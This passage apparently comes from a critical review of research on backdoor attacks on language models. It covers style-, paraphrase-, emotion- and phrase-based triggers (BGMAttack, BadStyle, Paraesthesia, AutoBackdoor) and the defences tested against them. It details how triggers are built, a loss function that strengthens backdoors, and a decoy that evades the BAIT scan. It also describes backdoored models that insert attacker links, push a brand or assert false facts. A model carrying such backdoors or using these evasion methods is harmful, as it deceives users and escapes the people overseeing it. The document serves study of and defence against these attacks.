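ChatGPT's text looks best on the first two measures, but much of the perplexity gap comes from SST-2, where perplexity fell from 234.9 to 76.6, compared with a drop from 30.2 to 23.9 on IMDB. Some of the grammar counts are also doubtful. Adding the five-word sentence about a 3D movie supposedly raised the average number of errors in an IMDB review from 10.0 to 27.4. Five words can't account for 17 more errors, so the insertion program probably changed the spacing or punctuation of the whole review.

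To check whether the attack changed the mix of sentence structures in the training data, the researchers compared clean and poisoned training sets with 1,000 clean texts. They used cross-entropy, which rises when the mixes differ. On AG News, the cross-entropy was 1.21 for clean training data, 1.24 with ChatGPT's paraphrases and 1.34 with the structure attack. A defender looking for an overused sentence pattern would therefore find little sign of ChatGPT's paraphrases.

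In the abstract, the researchers refer to "three distinct human cognition assessments", but the paper contains no study with human participants. The phrase appears to mean perplexity, grammar errors and similarity, all of which a program computed. The researchers also compared a few samples by eye, and they list the need for independent human evaluation as a limitation.

The closest evidence from human readers comes from You and Lowd's test, in which readers missed nearly all the rewrites made without a named style. BGMAttack's paraphrases might be easier to spot, because asking for very different wording leads the model to use strained synonyms, such as "digit" for finger or "gastronomy" for a restaurant's food.

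The wrong labels are a more serious weakness, because BGMAttack puts complaints labeled as praise into the training data. At a poisoning rate of 15%, someone who checked 20 random training examples would find about three whose labels contradict the text, and fluent prose makes those contradictions easier to see.

### The 2026 rerun on support tickets

Wei and colleagues reran BGMAttack as a baseline for their own method, BadStyle, using GPT-3.5 and nearly the same rewriting instruction. In one test, they planted the backdoor through a hidden system prompt and then gave the models 200 customer-support tickets. They counted an attack as successful if the model inserted the attacker's text into its reply.

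| Model | Fixed sentence: ASR | Fixed sentence: FPR | Paraphrase: ASR | Paraphrase: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 33.5% | 0.0% | 19.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0% | 0.0% | 28.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 41.5% | 2.0% |

The paraphrase was the weakest of nine triggers on Phi-4 and GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, only Shakespearean English did worse, at 3.0%. GPT-3.5 inserted the attacker's text for 57 of 200 paraphrased tickets (28.5%), but also for 41 of 200 ordinary ones. If the two sets were independent samples, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so it is not clear that the paraphrase had any effect on GPT-3.5. It did have some effect on GPT-4, which inserted the text for 83 paraphrased tickets and 4 ordinary ones.

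One reason for the poor result is that the hidden prompt contained only three ordinary examples and three triggered ones. Six texts are too few to separate the effects of paraphrasing from differences in subject matter. In the original attack, a classifier trained on roughly 1,000 poisoned film reviews or 7,500 poisoned Amazon reviews. Each review adjusted the classifier's weights slightly, so clues too weak to notice in any single text could add up.

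A named style such as biblical English avoids this problem because the model has already learned it. A prompt can name the style in two words, and the examples only have to confirm it. GPT-3.5's way of paraphrasing has no comparably clear description. Even "formal and polished" would fit many texts that people write.

Fine-tuning does not reliably solve the problem, however. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned four text-generating models on general instructions, with a poisoning rate of 20%. With standard training, the paraphrase trigger succeeded on between 6.5% and 54.0% of similar instructions, depending on the model. These models were trained on only 500 examples, so they received far fewer paraphrases than the original classifiers did. They also had to learn to produce a particular sentence within a longer answer, which is harder than learning to change one label.

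### Accidental activation

On support tickets, by contrast, most of the fine-tuned models' backdoors also activated on ordinary text. The backdoor in DeepSeek-14B activated on 98.5% of paraphrased tickets and 97.5% of ordinary ones, so the trigger made almost no difference. False positive rates were 86.5% on Phi-4 and 73.5% on Mistral. LLaMA-3.1 had a much lower rate, at 15.0%, but its success rate was only 54.5%. A company using any of these models would soon see the attacker's text in replies to ordinary customers.

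The ordinary tickets may already have resembled the trigger. In *customer support tickets*, apparently a copy of the dataset that Wei and colleagues used, many messages open with the hope that they reach the reader "well" and continue in similarly courteous, formulaic English. The dataset's page advertises a generator of synthetic tickets but does not identify who or what wrote these. If a language model wrote them, the backdoor was reacting to roughly the kind of text it had learned to recognise. Alternatively, the models may have learned to react to formal prose in general, which was less common in the instructions they trained on.

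Either way, real users create the same difficulty. People ask chatbots to correct their English, soften a complaint or tidy up a hurried email, and the result may carry the same traces as the attacker's paraphrase. The overall rate of accidental activation is then

accidental rate = m × r + (1 − m) × f

where m is the share of ordinary messages that a language model has rewritten, r is the rate at which the backdoor activates on those messages, and f is the rate on all others. Suppose that 10% of messages are rewritten and that users' rewrites look like the attacker's. With GPT-4's figures from the hidden-prompt test, the rate is 0.1 × 41.5% + 0.9 × 2.0%, or about 6%, three times the measured FPR. A more reliable backdoor would make things worse, since r would rise with the attack's success rate. A fixed sentence about a 3D movie does not have this problem, because customers have no reason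 to type it in a support ticket.

The original study could not have shown this, because its five datasets date from 2011 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed. Its clean accuracy was therefore measured on text with almost no machine paraphrases. On present-day reviews, the same classifier might mislabel every honest complaint that a customer had polished with a chatbot.

Harmless machine-written text in the training data would also weaken the attack. Suppose 15% of a two-label training set is poison and another 15% is genuine text that people had a model rewrite, correctly labelled and evenly split between the labels. Then 75% of the rewritten texts would have the attacker's label instead of 100%, and the genuine ones with the other label would act like REACT's counterexamples.

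How often users set off the backdoor by accident depends on how specific a trace the classifier has learned. Neither study tested this by trying to trigger the backdoor with a different paraphrasing model. If the classifier reacts to text from language models in general, many users will set it off. If it reacts only to text from the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, accidents will be rarer, but the attacker will lose the trigger when OpenAI changes or withdraws that model. The BGMAttack paper lists changes to the ChatGPT service as a limitation. An attacker who runs a fixed model locally avoids that dependence, but other people's tools may still write similarly enough to set off the backdoor.

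## BadStyle: style triggers for models that generate text

LLMBkd and BGMAttack were designed for classifiers, where a backdoor only has to change one label. A backdoor in a chatbot may have to add a particular sentence to an otherwise normal answer. In April 2026, Wei and colleagues introduced BadStyle, an attack that uses named styles as triggers. In their tests on support tickets, BGMAttack's paraphrases, which follow no named style, were poor at triggering the added sentence. They planted backdoors with either a hidden system prompt or light fine-tuning. The same style could succeed almost every time or almost never, depending on the model and the planting method.

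### How LLaMA-3.1 writes the triggers

LLaMA-3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, rewrites ordinary text in one of six styles: biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal, or "structure", which means step-by-step exposition. The instruction gives the model the role of a professional rewriter and includes sample pairs. Under the instruction, the rewrite must not add, drop or change any information, and it must be natural and fluent, with nothing anomalous in it. The attacker can try the rewrites on a small test set and revise the instruction if they work badly.

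The model does not always follow these constraints. One question in the paper is what kind of data structure can represent a relationship between entities in a database. The step-by-step version tells the reader to identify a structure, assess it and confirm its use, which is a different request. The biblical version contains "betwixt", although the researchers advise attackers to avoid styles with rare language.

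The backdoor inserts a single line inviting the reader to visit a website. If a company uses the model to draft replies to customers, an employee might send the line to a customer or save it in the company's knowledge base. This target also makes the results easier to interpret than those for classifiers, because a garbled rewrite is unlikely to make a clean chatbot recommend that particular website. Shen and colleagues found that such rewrites can push a clean classifier towards the attacker's label.

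### A hidden prompt that states the rule

In the first setting, the attacker hides instructions in the system prompt and does not change the model's weights. The instructions tell the model to answer every request normally and also insert the attacker's line if the request is in a named style. A poisoned classifier has to learn the link between style and label from its training data, but here the prompt states the link. The test therefore measures only whether a model recognises the style and follows the rule.

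Wei and colleagues used LLaMA-3.1 and STRAP, an older style-transfer system, to rewrite 200 news items in biblical, poetic and Shakespearean styles. GPT-3.5 gave the attacker's label to LLaMA's versions more often in all three styles, and LLaMA's text had lower perplexity. Because the prompt names the style, the result mainly shows that LLaMA-3.1 writes more recognisable imitations.

The researchers then tested seven models on two classification tasks. The attacker's target label was "technology" in AG News, which has four topics, and "village" in DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries with fourteen categories. The table gives average success rates over the seven models.

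| Trigger | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 88.6% | 65.2% |
| Fixed sentence | about 95% | 90.3% |
| Biblical | 96.7% | 76.3% |
| Poetry | 91.2% | 85.5% |
| Shakespeare | 99.0% | about 72% |

The paper describes the styles as competitive with or superior to the older triggers. The styles usually outperformed the rare word, but the fixed sentence did better than poetry on AG News and better than all six styles on DBPedia.

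These rates also seem to include texts that already belonged to the attacker's category. The percentages fit a count over all 800 AG News test items, of which 200 are about technology, so a model that ignored the trigger would score about 25%. Excluding those 200 items makes little difference for strong triggers. If the model labelled all of them correctly, the biblical style's rate would fall from 96.7% to 95.6%. But the rare word's rate on Mistral, the lowest result in its average, would fall from 55.5% to 40.7%.

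For the support tickets, Wei and colleagues wrote the hidden prompts using only general instructions, as an attacker would if they did not know where a company would use the model. The table shows success rates on 200 tickets, with false positive rates in brackets.

| Trigger | Phi-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 36.5% (2.5%) | 43.5% (2.0%) | 90.0% (0%) |
| Fixed sentence | 33.5% (0%) | 85.0% (0%) | 90.0% (0%) |
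| Biblical | 31.5% (0%) | 89.5% (7.0%) | 90.0% (0%) |
| Poetry | 30.5% (3.0%) | 69.0% (17.0%) | 91.5% (0%) |
| Shakespeare | 23.0% (1.0%) | 3.0% (2.0%) | 88.5% (0%) |
| Informal | 29.5% (6.0%) | 73.0% (4.5%) | 59.5% (0%) |
| Legal | 35.5% (0.5%) | 85.0% (26.5%) | 83.5% (0%) |
| Structure | 41.0% (0.5%) | 94.5% (10.5%) | 88.0% (0%) |

On GPT-4, the fixed sentence about a 3D movie succeeds on as many tickets as the biblical style and three fewer than the poetry style. On GPT-3.5, the step-by-step style has the highest success rate, but it also inserts the attacker's line into one in ten ordinary replies, while the fixed sentence never does. The only reason to prefer a style in this setting would therefore be that it is harder to notice.

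Wei and colleagues note that the attack works better on more capable models, which they attribute to better comprehension of the text. But Phi-4 also failed on two thirds of the tickets that contained the fixed sentence, so recognising styles can't be its main obstacle. It probably had trouble following the rule. GPT-3.5's 3.0% for Shakespeare is also hard to attribute to poor recognition. The seven models averaged 99.0% on AG News, which means each scored at least 92%, so GPT-3.5 evidently could identify Shakespearean English in news items. The paper doesn't explain the failure on tickets.

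### The effect of the training objective

The second setting used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It used the same four models as the BGMAttack rerun and the same 500 instructions, some of them poisoned. For a triggered instruction, the desired output was a normal answer followed by the attacker's line.

Fine-tuning usually minimises the average of −ln p over all the tokens in the desired output. If the normal answer has 188 tokens and the attacker's line has 12, the line makes up 6% of the tokens, so a model can reach a fairly low loss by answering well and ignoring the trigger. Most of the line is also easy to predict once it has begun, so the hard part to learn is probably the single choice at the end of the answer between stopping and starting the line.

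Wei and colleagues add two terms that concern only the attacker's line:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ₁ × force + λ₂ × suppress

force = −(1/n) × [ln p(t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ)], on triggered examples

suppress = −(1/n) × [ln(1 − p(t₁)) + … + ln(1 − p(tₙ))], on ordinary examples

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the line, p is the probability the model gives each of them after the normal answer, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms. In the example above, each token of the line has a weight of 1/200 in the ordinary loss. With λ₁ set to 1, the force term adds 1/12, which makes each token's total weight about 18 times as large.

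The next table shows attack success rates on general instructions. The last column comes from the study's later detection experiment, which repeated the training ten times and appears to have used the added terms.

| Trigger | Mistral, ordinary loss | LLaMA-3.1, ordinary loss | LLaMA-3.1, added terms | LLaMA-3.1, ten-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.5% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
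| Fixed sentence | 99.5% | 74.5% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Biblical | 91.5% | 50.5% | 96.0% | 68.4% |
| Poetry | 92.0% | 10.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Shakespeare | 81.5% | 11.0% | 94.0% | 89.7% |
| Informal | 59.0% | 8.0% | 90.5% | 49.3% |
| Legal | 58.0% | 2.0% | 63.0% | 62.7% |
| Structure | 86.5% | 1.5% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

With the ordinary loss, five of the six styles succeed only 1.5% to 11% of the time on LLaMA-3.1. The added loss terms raise the success rate by 83 percentage points for the Shakespeare style and 92.5 for the step-by-step style. Poor writing can't explain the low rates, because the same generator wrote all the triggers, and the step-by-step style succeeded 86.5% of the time on Mistral with the ordinary loss. Unfamiliarity with the styles can't explain them either, because LLaMA-3.1 wrote the triggers itself.

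An attack's success thus depends on the trigger, the model and the training objective, and a comparison of triggers under one objective may not hold under another. On LLaMA-3.1, the rare word leads the step-by-step style by 97 points with the ordinary loss but by only 6 with the added terms. Even with those terms, BGMAttack's paraphrases reached only 17.0% on this model.

The paper reports an average gain of around 30 points for the styles, but the gain was about 71 points on LLaMA-3.1 and 17 on the other three models. Results also evidently vary a good deal between training runs. Two styles score much lower when averaged over ten runs than in the single results, with biblical English falling from 96.0% to 68.4% and the informal style from 90.5% to 49.3%. Shakespeare and the step-by-step style still do well in the ten-run averages, so the main finding does not depend on one lucky run.

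Training the model more strongly to produce the line can also make the line appear without the trigger, despite the suppression term. On LLaMA-3.1, the false positive rate rose from 1.5% to 19.5% for the fixed-sentence trigger and from 1.0% to 13.0% for the legal-style trigger.

Wei and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on support tickets, which had not been used in training. The biblical style succeeded on 97% to 100% of triggered tickets across the four models, with false positive rates of 1.0% to 2.5%. The fixed, hand-written sentence succeeded on 89.5% to 99.5%, but LLaMA-3.1 also inserted the attacker's line into 36.5% of replies to ordinary tickets. The sentence is about 3D movies, which few customers mention, so the model must have learned a broader trigger than the exact sentence. The legal style had an even higher false positive rate on LLaMA-3.1, 73.5%, perhaps because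 the tickets are formally worded. In this test, the biblical style was clearly more useful to an attacker than the fixed sentence.

### Detection by input and by output

Text rewritten in these styles had lower perplexity than text with the older triggers, and sometimes lower than the original text. The step-by-step rewrites of general instructions averaged 10.75, compared with 19.12 for the originals. However, Wei and colleagues measured perplexity with LLaMA-3.1, which also wrote the rewrites, and a model tends to assign low perplexity to its own text. GPT-3.5's paraphrases had similarly low scores, so this probably isn't the whole explanation, but a second scoring model would have made the comparison fairer.

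Wei and colleagues also tested ONION, which flags individual odd words and had already failed against LLMBkd's biblical style, and BAIT, a newer defence that searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT relies on the observation that a backdoored model will often complete the attacker's text once it has the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as that first token, after a range of ordinary prompts. Most tokens lead to continuations that vary with the prompt, so BAIT flags the model if one leads to the same continuation every time. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites BAIT's original results on 153 models, where its average AUC was 0.98, against roughly 0.61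 for competing methods.

The table shows the share of triggered texts that ONION flagged, over two datasets and two scoring models. It also shows how many of the 40 backdoored models per trigger BAIT found the attacker's line in.

| Trigger | ONION | BAIT | BAIT, with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 78.5–83.0% | 32 | 14 |
| Fixed sentence | 8.0–10.0% | 38 | 17 |
| Biblical | 0% | 33 | 11 |
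| Poetry | 0–6.5% | 39 | 10 |
| Shakespeare | 0.5–6.5% | 35 | 14 |
| Informal | 1.5–11.0% | 39 | 8 |
| Legal | 0–0.5% | 37 | 8 |
| Structure | 0–1.0% | 37 | 13 |
| Ordinary text | 1.5–3.0% | – | – |

ONION works well only against the rare-word trigger. It misses at least nine in ten of the fixed-sentence triggers, so a style trigger has little advantage over a fixed sentence in evading it.

BAIT found the attacker's line in 220 of the 240 models with style backdoors (92%) and in 70 of the 80 with a rare word or fixed sentence as the trigger (88%). Disguising the trigger gave no protection because BAIT does not search for triggers. To evade the scan, Wei and colleagues trained the models to reproduce a harmless decoy sentence as well. Detection then fell to 27% for the styles and 39% for the two older triggers. The researchers counted a detection only when BAIT recovered the attacker's line,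 so some of the misses may be models that BAIT flagged because of the decoy. A company that rejected every flagged model would still avoid those, but it would also reject some good models, because BAIT can report memorised text as an attack. On a clean LLaMA-3.1, it reported a standard line of web-page code.

None of these tests involved human readers, so the paper's claim that the triggers are "imperceptible" is unproven. In You and Lowd's study, readers spotted most of the film reviews written in a biblical style, and a support ticket in that style would presumably be at least as easy to spot.

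### Paraesthesia: emotional tone as the trigger

An emotional tone would look less out of place in a complaint. *GREAT* (2025) had already used generated angry text to plant backdoors during training from human feedback. Its angry requests covered six broad topics with 20 hand-picked scenarios each, and a lookup table varied the profanity to suit the style. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) extended the idea to other emotions with an attack called Paraesthesia.

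The attacker chooses whether the emotion is positive or negative, and intense or subdued. A language model writes eight versions of each instruction in that tone, and a program keeps the one that an automatic metric scores as most similar in meaning to the original. The paper sets a minimum score of 0.8, but the program keeps the best version even if none reaches it, so the threshold never excludes an instruction, however badly the rewrites distort it.

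With 1% of the training data poisoned, the emotional-tone attack succeeded 98.25% to 100% of the time on four models of about 7 billion parameters, across two classification tasks and one instruction-following task. This does not necessarily make emotional tone a much stronger trigger than BadStyle's styles, which needed added loss terms and a poisoning rate of 20%. The emotional-tone attack used more poisoned examples, because 1% of its larger training set is 364 instructions, while 20% of BadStyle's 500 is 100. Its attacker's text was also easier to learn because it replaced the normal answer instead of following it, so all of the ordinary loss on a poisoned example concerned that text and was not diluted by a long answer.

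Rare words show how much such details matter. In Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, a rare word succeeded at least 91.5% of the time with the ordinary loss. In Liu and colleagues' instruction-following test, a different rare word succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. An attack that needs two particular words together succeeded 86% to 92% of the time in the same test, so words can work as triggers there. The single word probably failed because of something specific to that set-up.

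Liu and colleagues checked whether the models were reacting to emotion or just to capital letters, repeated punctuation and emoji. They added these features to neutral requests and removed them from emotional ones. The figures are averages over the four models on 500 instructions.

| Input | ASR |
|---|---|
| Neutral request | 0% |
| With capital letters | 3.4% |
| With repeated punctuation | 5.8% |
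| With emoji | 31.0% |
| With all three | 45.3% |
| Full emotional rewrite | 98.4% |
| Emotional rewrite without these features | 93.1% |

The wording alone is enough to trigger the backdoor, since removing the surface features lowers success by only about 5 points. In a separate test, rewriting emotional requests back into neutral language reduced success to zero. The surface features by themselves, when combined, triggered the backdoor almost half the time, and 65.6% of the time on one model, so the paper goes too far in concluding that they cannot do so.

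As with BGMAttack, ordinary users could trigger the backdoor by accident, since they lose their temper, plead and type in capitals. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker can't send inputs to the finished model, so only these users would activate it. Their complaints about a fixed, irrelevant answer would quickly expose the backdoor. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor trained on anger also responds to enthusiasm. If it does, accidents would be more common.

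The attack still succeeded more than 97% of the time against ONION. The researchers tried CUBE, which removes clusters of unusual training texts, on only one dataset, where it caught none of the planted questions. They say emotional and neutral texts overlap too much for clustering to separate them, but the attack relies on their earlier observation that the two form distinct clusters inside the model. CUBE more likely failed because the dataset contained only 55 planted questions, too few for it to pick out as a group.

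Four passes of further training on clean data also left most of the backdoor in place, with attack success rates of 94.1% on one model and 90.4% on another. CleanGen, however, cut success from 99.55% to 0%. During generation, it compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a trusted clean model and replaces any token that the suspect model favours far more strongly than the clean model does. Like BAIT, it examines the output, so the form of the trigger does not matter. However, the defender needs a clean model trained for the same task.

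### Removing a style backdoor by planting another

A defence from June 2026 needs no clean reference model, and its authors did test it on a style trigger. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first compared how different triggers change a model's internal activations:

change caused by a trigger = average of (activation with the trigger − activation without it)

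In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type, such as biblical and Shakespearean English, caused changes in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. The similarity between a style trigger and a meaningless-word trigger was 0.6 to 0.8 when both backdoors had the same aim, such as making the model comply with harmful requests.

The defence uses this overlap. The defender plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave properly when that trigger appears. If the attacker's backdoor relies on the same internal changes, this training should disable it too. The procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

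With a made-up word as the dummy trigger, the defence reduced the success rate of a Shakespearean trigger that the defender did not know from 92.9% to 7.1% on Llama-3.1. When the defender controlled the original training and planted the dummy during it, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 2.0%. Training the finished model to refuse harmful requests, without a dummy, left the success rate at 87.9%. An older GPT-2 system produced the Shakespearean rewrites, so the defence has not been tested on styles written by a modern model.

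The jailbreak figures may also exaggerate what the backdoor contributed. Iwahana and colleagues counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success. Llama models with a random-string or sentence-structure backdoor, and no training on any style, failed to refuse 86% and 83% of harmful requests in biblical English, but only 3% to 5% of the same requests in plain wording. Either the style itself gets past the model's safeguards, or the rewriting garbles the requests so badly that they contain little to refuse. There is no such control for Shakespeare, so the model might have reached much of the original 92.9% without the backdoor.

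A second test avoids this problem and is closer to BadStyle, because the backdoor makes the model open its answer with a fixed insult, which no clean model would do by accident. On Mistral, the defence cut the Shakespearean trigger's success rate from 98.5% to 0%, but the model's helpfulness score also fell, from 4.54 to 3.92 out of 10.

The defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. When the dummy produced the insult but the unknown backdoor was a jailbreak triggered by a random string, the attack success rate fell only from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama-3.1 and from 82.8% to 48.5% on Qwen2.5, and it did not fall on Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies that produce different behaviors, which would take more computing and might make the model less useful.

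## AutoBackdoor: an agent that chooses its own trigger phrase

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps, each building on its earlier output. The agent picks an ordinary phrase that suits the topic, such as "fast food", and writes natural questions around it. The resulting triggers fit their context, whereas BadStyle's depend on a distinctive writing style. An attack with 100 poisoned examples took about 21 minutes and cost roughly 30 cents. The researchers conclude that such backdoors are more effective and harder to remove than hand-designed ones, but most of their results show little difference between the two.

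### How the agent builds the training data

The agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The attacker gives it a topic, a type of trigger and a target, such as a brand that the backdoored model should recommend. The agent first proposes a trigger phrase that fits the topic and blends into a request. It then writes pairs of instructions and responses. Each instruction must contain the exact phrase without hinting at the target, and its response must mention the target without repeating the phrase.

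The same agent or a second one checks whether the phrase in each pair fits naturally in the instruction, and whether the response includes the target while still answering the request. If a fault looks fixable, such as an awkwardly placed phrase, the agent revises and rechecks the pair for up to three rounds. It discards pairs that are still off-topic, ungrammatical or conspicuous after that. The paper's pseudocode differs by adding a revised pair to the data without a second check. A program then fine-tunes the target model on the remaining pairs, mixed with ordinary instructions.

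The agent's review does not use the model under attack, unlike the revision loop in Zhang and colleagues' attack on retrieval systems. The agent judges only how an example reads, so it can remove clumsy sentences but can't tell whether the target model will learn the trigger phrase or whether users commonly type it. Li and colleagues did not test the system without the review step, so the effect of that step is unknown.

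The agent's triggers were also obvious enough that a person could think of them in seconds. In a test with five brands, it chose the product category each time, such as "coffee shop" for Starbucks and "electric car" for Tesla. The agent mainly saves the work of writing a hundred or more examples around the phrase.

### Success compared with hand-designed triggers

The paper's two main tasks both involve McDonald's. In biased recommendation, the model should name the company whenever a question contains "fast food". In hallucination injection, it should answer questions about AI companies by claiming that McDonald's is one. The researchers fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary instructions and between 10 and 200 poisoned ones. They count 100 poisoned examples as a poisoning rate of 10%.

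The four baselines use hand-written triggers. Two versions of BadNets insert the made-up word "BadMagic", one at a random point and the other in a fixed position. VPI (virtual prompt injection) puts a phrase about OpenAI before the question, and MTBA scatters several triggers through the question. The table shows attack success rates at 10% poisoning.

| Trigger | Recommendation: LLaMA-3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | Hallucination: LLaMA-3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
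|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, random position | 76.7% | 90.4% | 84.2% | 97.1% | 96.1% | 52.9% |
| BadNets, prefix | 98.3% | 98.5% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% | 88.2% |
| VPI | 94.0% | 96.2% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% | 46.9% |
| MTBA | 86.1% | 86.4% | 84.6% | 98.6% | 96.1% | 48.7% |
| AutoBackdoor | 89.0% | 92.8% | 82.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 43.7% |

On LLaMA-3.1, the agent's phrase succeeded on 89.0% of recommendation questions and the hand-written prefix on 98.3%. The test had 50 questions, so those rates correspond to about 44 and 49 successes. If the two triggers were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would arise by chance roughly 11% of the time. But the agent's phrase trails the prefix in five of the table's six columns and ties in the other, so the prefix is probably somewhat more reliable. The agent's phrase has mixed results against the other three baselines.

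Li and colleagues write in the text that their method outperforms VPI and MTBA at hallucination on Qwen2.5, but it has the lowest success rate of all five attacks there. They also claim success rates above 90% with 200 poisoned examples. This holds in five of the six cases, but the rate for hallucination on Qwen2.5 is 63.1%. The attack also worked on a commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, with a success rate of 98.0% after the researchers uploaded 100 poisoned examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

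Some of this success does not depend on the backdoor, since an unpoisoned LLaMA-3.1 already named McDonald's in 33.4% of its answers about fast food. A random choice among restaurant chains would name any one of them far less often, although the researchers describe this rate as no better than random guessing. With ten poisoned examples, LLaMA-3.1's rate rose to 60.7%, an increase of about 27 points. Qwen2.5's rate with ten examples was 30.8%, lower than that of the unpoisoned LLaMA-3.1. Without a clean baseline for Qwen2.5, it is unclear whether those examples had any effect.

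In the paper's sample prompts for the recommendation task, three of the four hand-designed baseline attacks also mention fast food, and the prefix example is the same question as AutoBackdoor's with "BadMagic" added. A model trained on such data may learn to name McDonald's whenever fast food comes up, with or without the made-up word. The five attacks in the table may therefore be partly the same backdoor. Asking the baseline models the same questions without their trigger words would settle this, but the paper includes no such test.

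### Scores from a GPT-4 judge

The stronger argument for AutoBackdoor is its stealth. In the recommendation task, a GPT-4 judge flagged 5% to 8% of the agent's prompts, compared with 40% to 70% of the VPI and MTBA prompts and nearly all of those containing "BadMagic". GPT-4 also rated prompts from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning no visible sign of a trigger. The agent's prompts averaged 5.00 at every poisoning rate on every model. In the recommendation task, BadNets scored about 2.0, VPI about 3.2 and MTBA between 3.4 and 3.7.

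An average of exactly 5.00 means that essentially every prompt got the top score, so the scale can't show whether the review step improved the prompts or whether another phrase would have been even stealthier. The average is also hard to reconcile with the judge's other verdicts. If even 5% of the prompts had scored 4, the average would have been 4.95, so the ratings and the detection rates must come from different instructions or different prompts.

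The judge's rating instructions also made the baselines easier to mark down, because they give "BadMagic", a word that two of the four attacks insert, as an example of an odd token. The agent's prompts, by contrast, had already passed a review by another OpenAI model for much the same qualities that the judge rates, namely fluent wording, relevance and natural placement. A judge from another developer would have given more independent evidence. One caption describes the triggers as difficult to detect "even by human evaluators", but the paper reports no study with people.

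VPI should have been tested more fairly. Li and colleagues themselves explain that the original attack changes a model's behaviour on chosen topics, and *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as semantically triggered, meaning that it responds to what a request is about. In the rerun, its trigger is an unrelated remark about OpenAI placed before a question about late-night food. If a person had chosen "fast food" as the trigger, the prompts would presumably have looked just as innocent. The experiment shows that a trigger phrase is harder to spot when it fits the topic, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent chooses better phrases than a person.

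This kind of attack is also harder to detect when prompts are inspected one at a time. With 100 poisoned examples among 1,100, one exact phrase recurs in at least 9% of the instructions, and the same brand appears in every poisoned response. Counting which words occur together, as Gururangan and colleagues did to find "nobody", would reveal the pattern. The defender would still have to decide whether it was suspicious, since McDonald's is natural to mention in an answer about fast food.

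### Innocent requests that contain the trigger

A trigger phrase that attracts no attention is usually one that people already use. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting trade-off from experience in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a United States intelligence research programme on finding backdoors. They found that random words were more specific as triggers but easier to notice. Common phrases were more likely to escape notice, but they also appeared in the messages of users who did not intend to trigger anything.

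How much this matters depends on what the backdoor does. Suppose a service receives 100,000 questions a day and one in a thousand contains "fast food". By the paper's figures for LLaMA-3.1 with 200 poisoned examples, about 97 of those 100 answers would name McDonald's, compared with 33 from the unpoisoned model. Each answer would look normal by itself, and nobody would have to send the trigger on purpose. An attacker promoting the brand wants to reach these users, so their questions shouldn't be counted as false positives.

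The hallucination backdoor would be easy to notice, because the first person to ask about AI companies would read that McDonald's is one of them. However natural it looks, a common phrase is a poor trigger for this backdoor and for any backdoor meant to work only for the attacker, such as one that leaks data on command.

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses the term "benign trigger" for conditions that arise in ordinary use, such as the length or language a user requests. Other attackers look for natural but rare words. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker steers the conversation so that the trigger appears in the model's own answer. The attack's designers counted candidate words in three large collections of chatbot conversations and chose "dormant", which is uncommon in all three.

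Another way to make a trigger rare is to require several ordinary words together. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* tested this on data-leaking agents. Requiring two words instead of one reduced accidental activation from about 1% of ordinary queries to 0.2% or 0.3%, while attack success stayed above 96%. But those queries were general, and a company whose business matches the trigger words would see more accidental activations.

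AutoBackdoor's evaluation has no comparable false positive rate. Li and colleagues report only that GPT-4 rated the backdoored models' answers to general questions at about 7 out of 10. Such questions can't show whether related words, such as "restaurant" or "snack", also activate the backdoor. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) has a more informative design. The attacker picks a word in the background of a request, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposes 8 to 15 synonyms. A language model then checks that the reworded requests are fluent and still call for the same answer. Because the triggered and clean prompts differ only in that word, a change in behaviour can be traced to it.

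### Peer review

AutoBackdoor was much less successful on a harder task. The researchers collected 2,247 papers with their reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write reviews. The backdoor was meant to make the model recommend "strong accept" when a paper contained the trigger. One trigger was a sentence calling the study an important milestone in its field, and the other was a paragraph of similar praise.

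On 100 test papers, the sentence succeeded 8% of the time at 10% poisoning, 21% at 30%, 32% at 40% and 56% at 50%. The paragraph reached at most 51%. The researchers got these results only by training the model on clean reviews first and adding the poisoned ones afterwards. When they mixed clean and poisoned reviews from the start, success stayed below 23%. They do not report how often the model recommends "strong accept" without a trigger, but the 8% result suggests this is rare.

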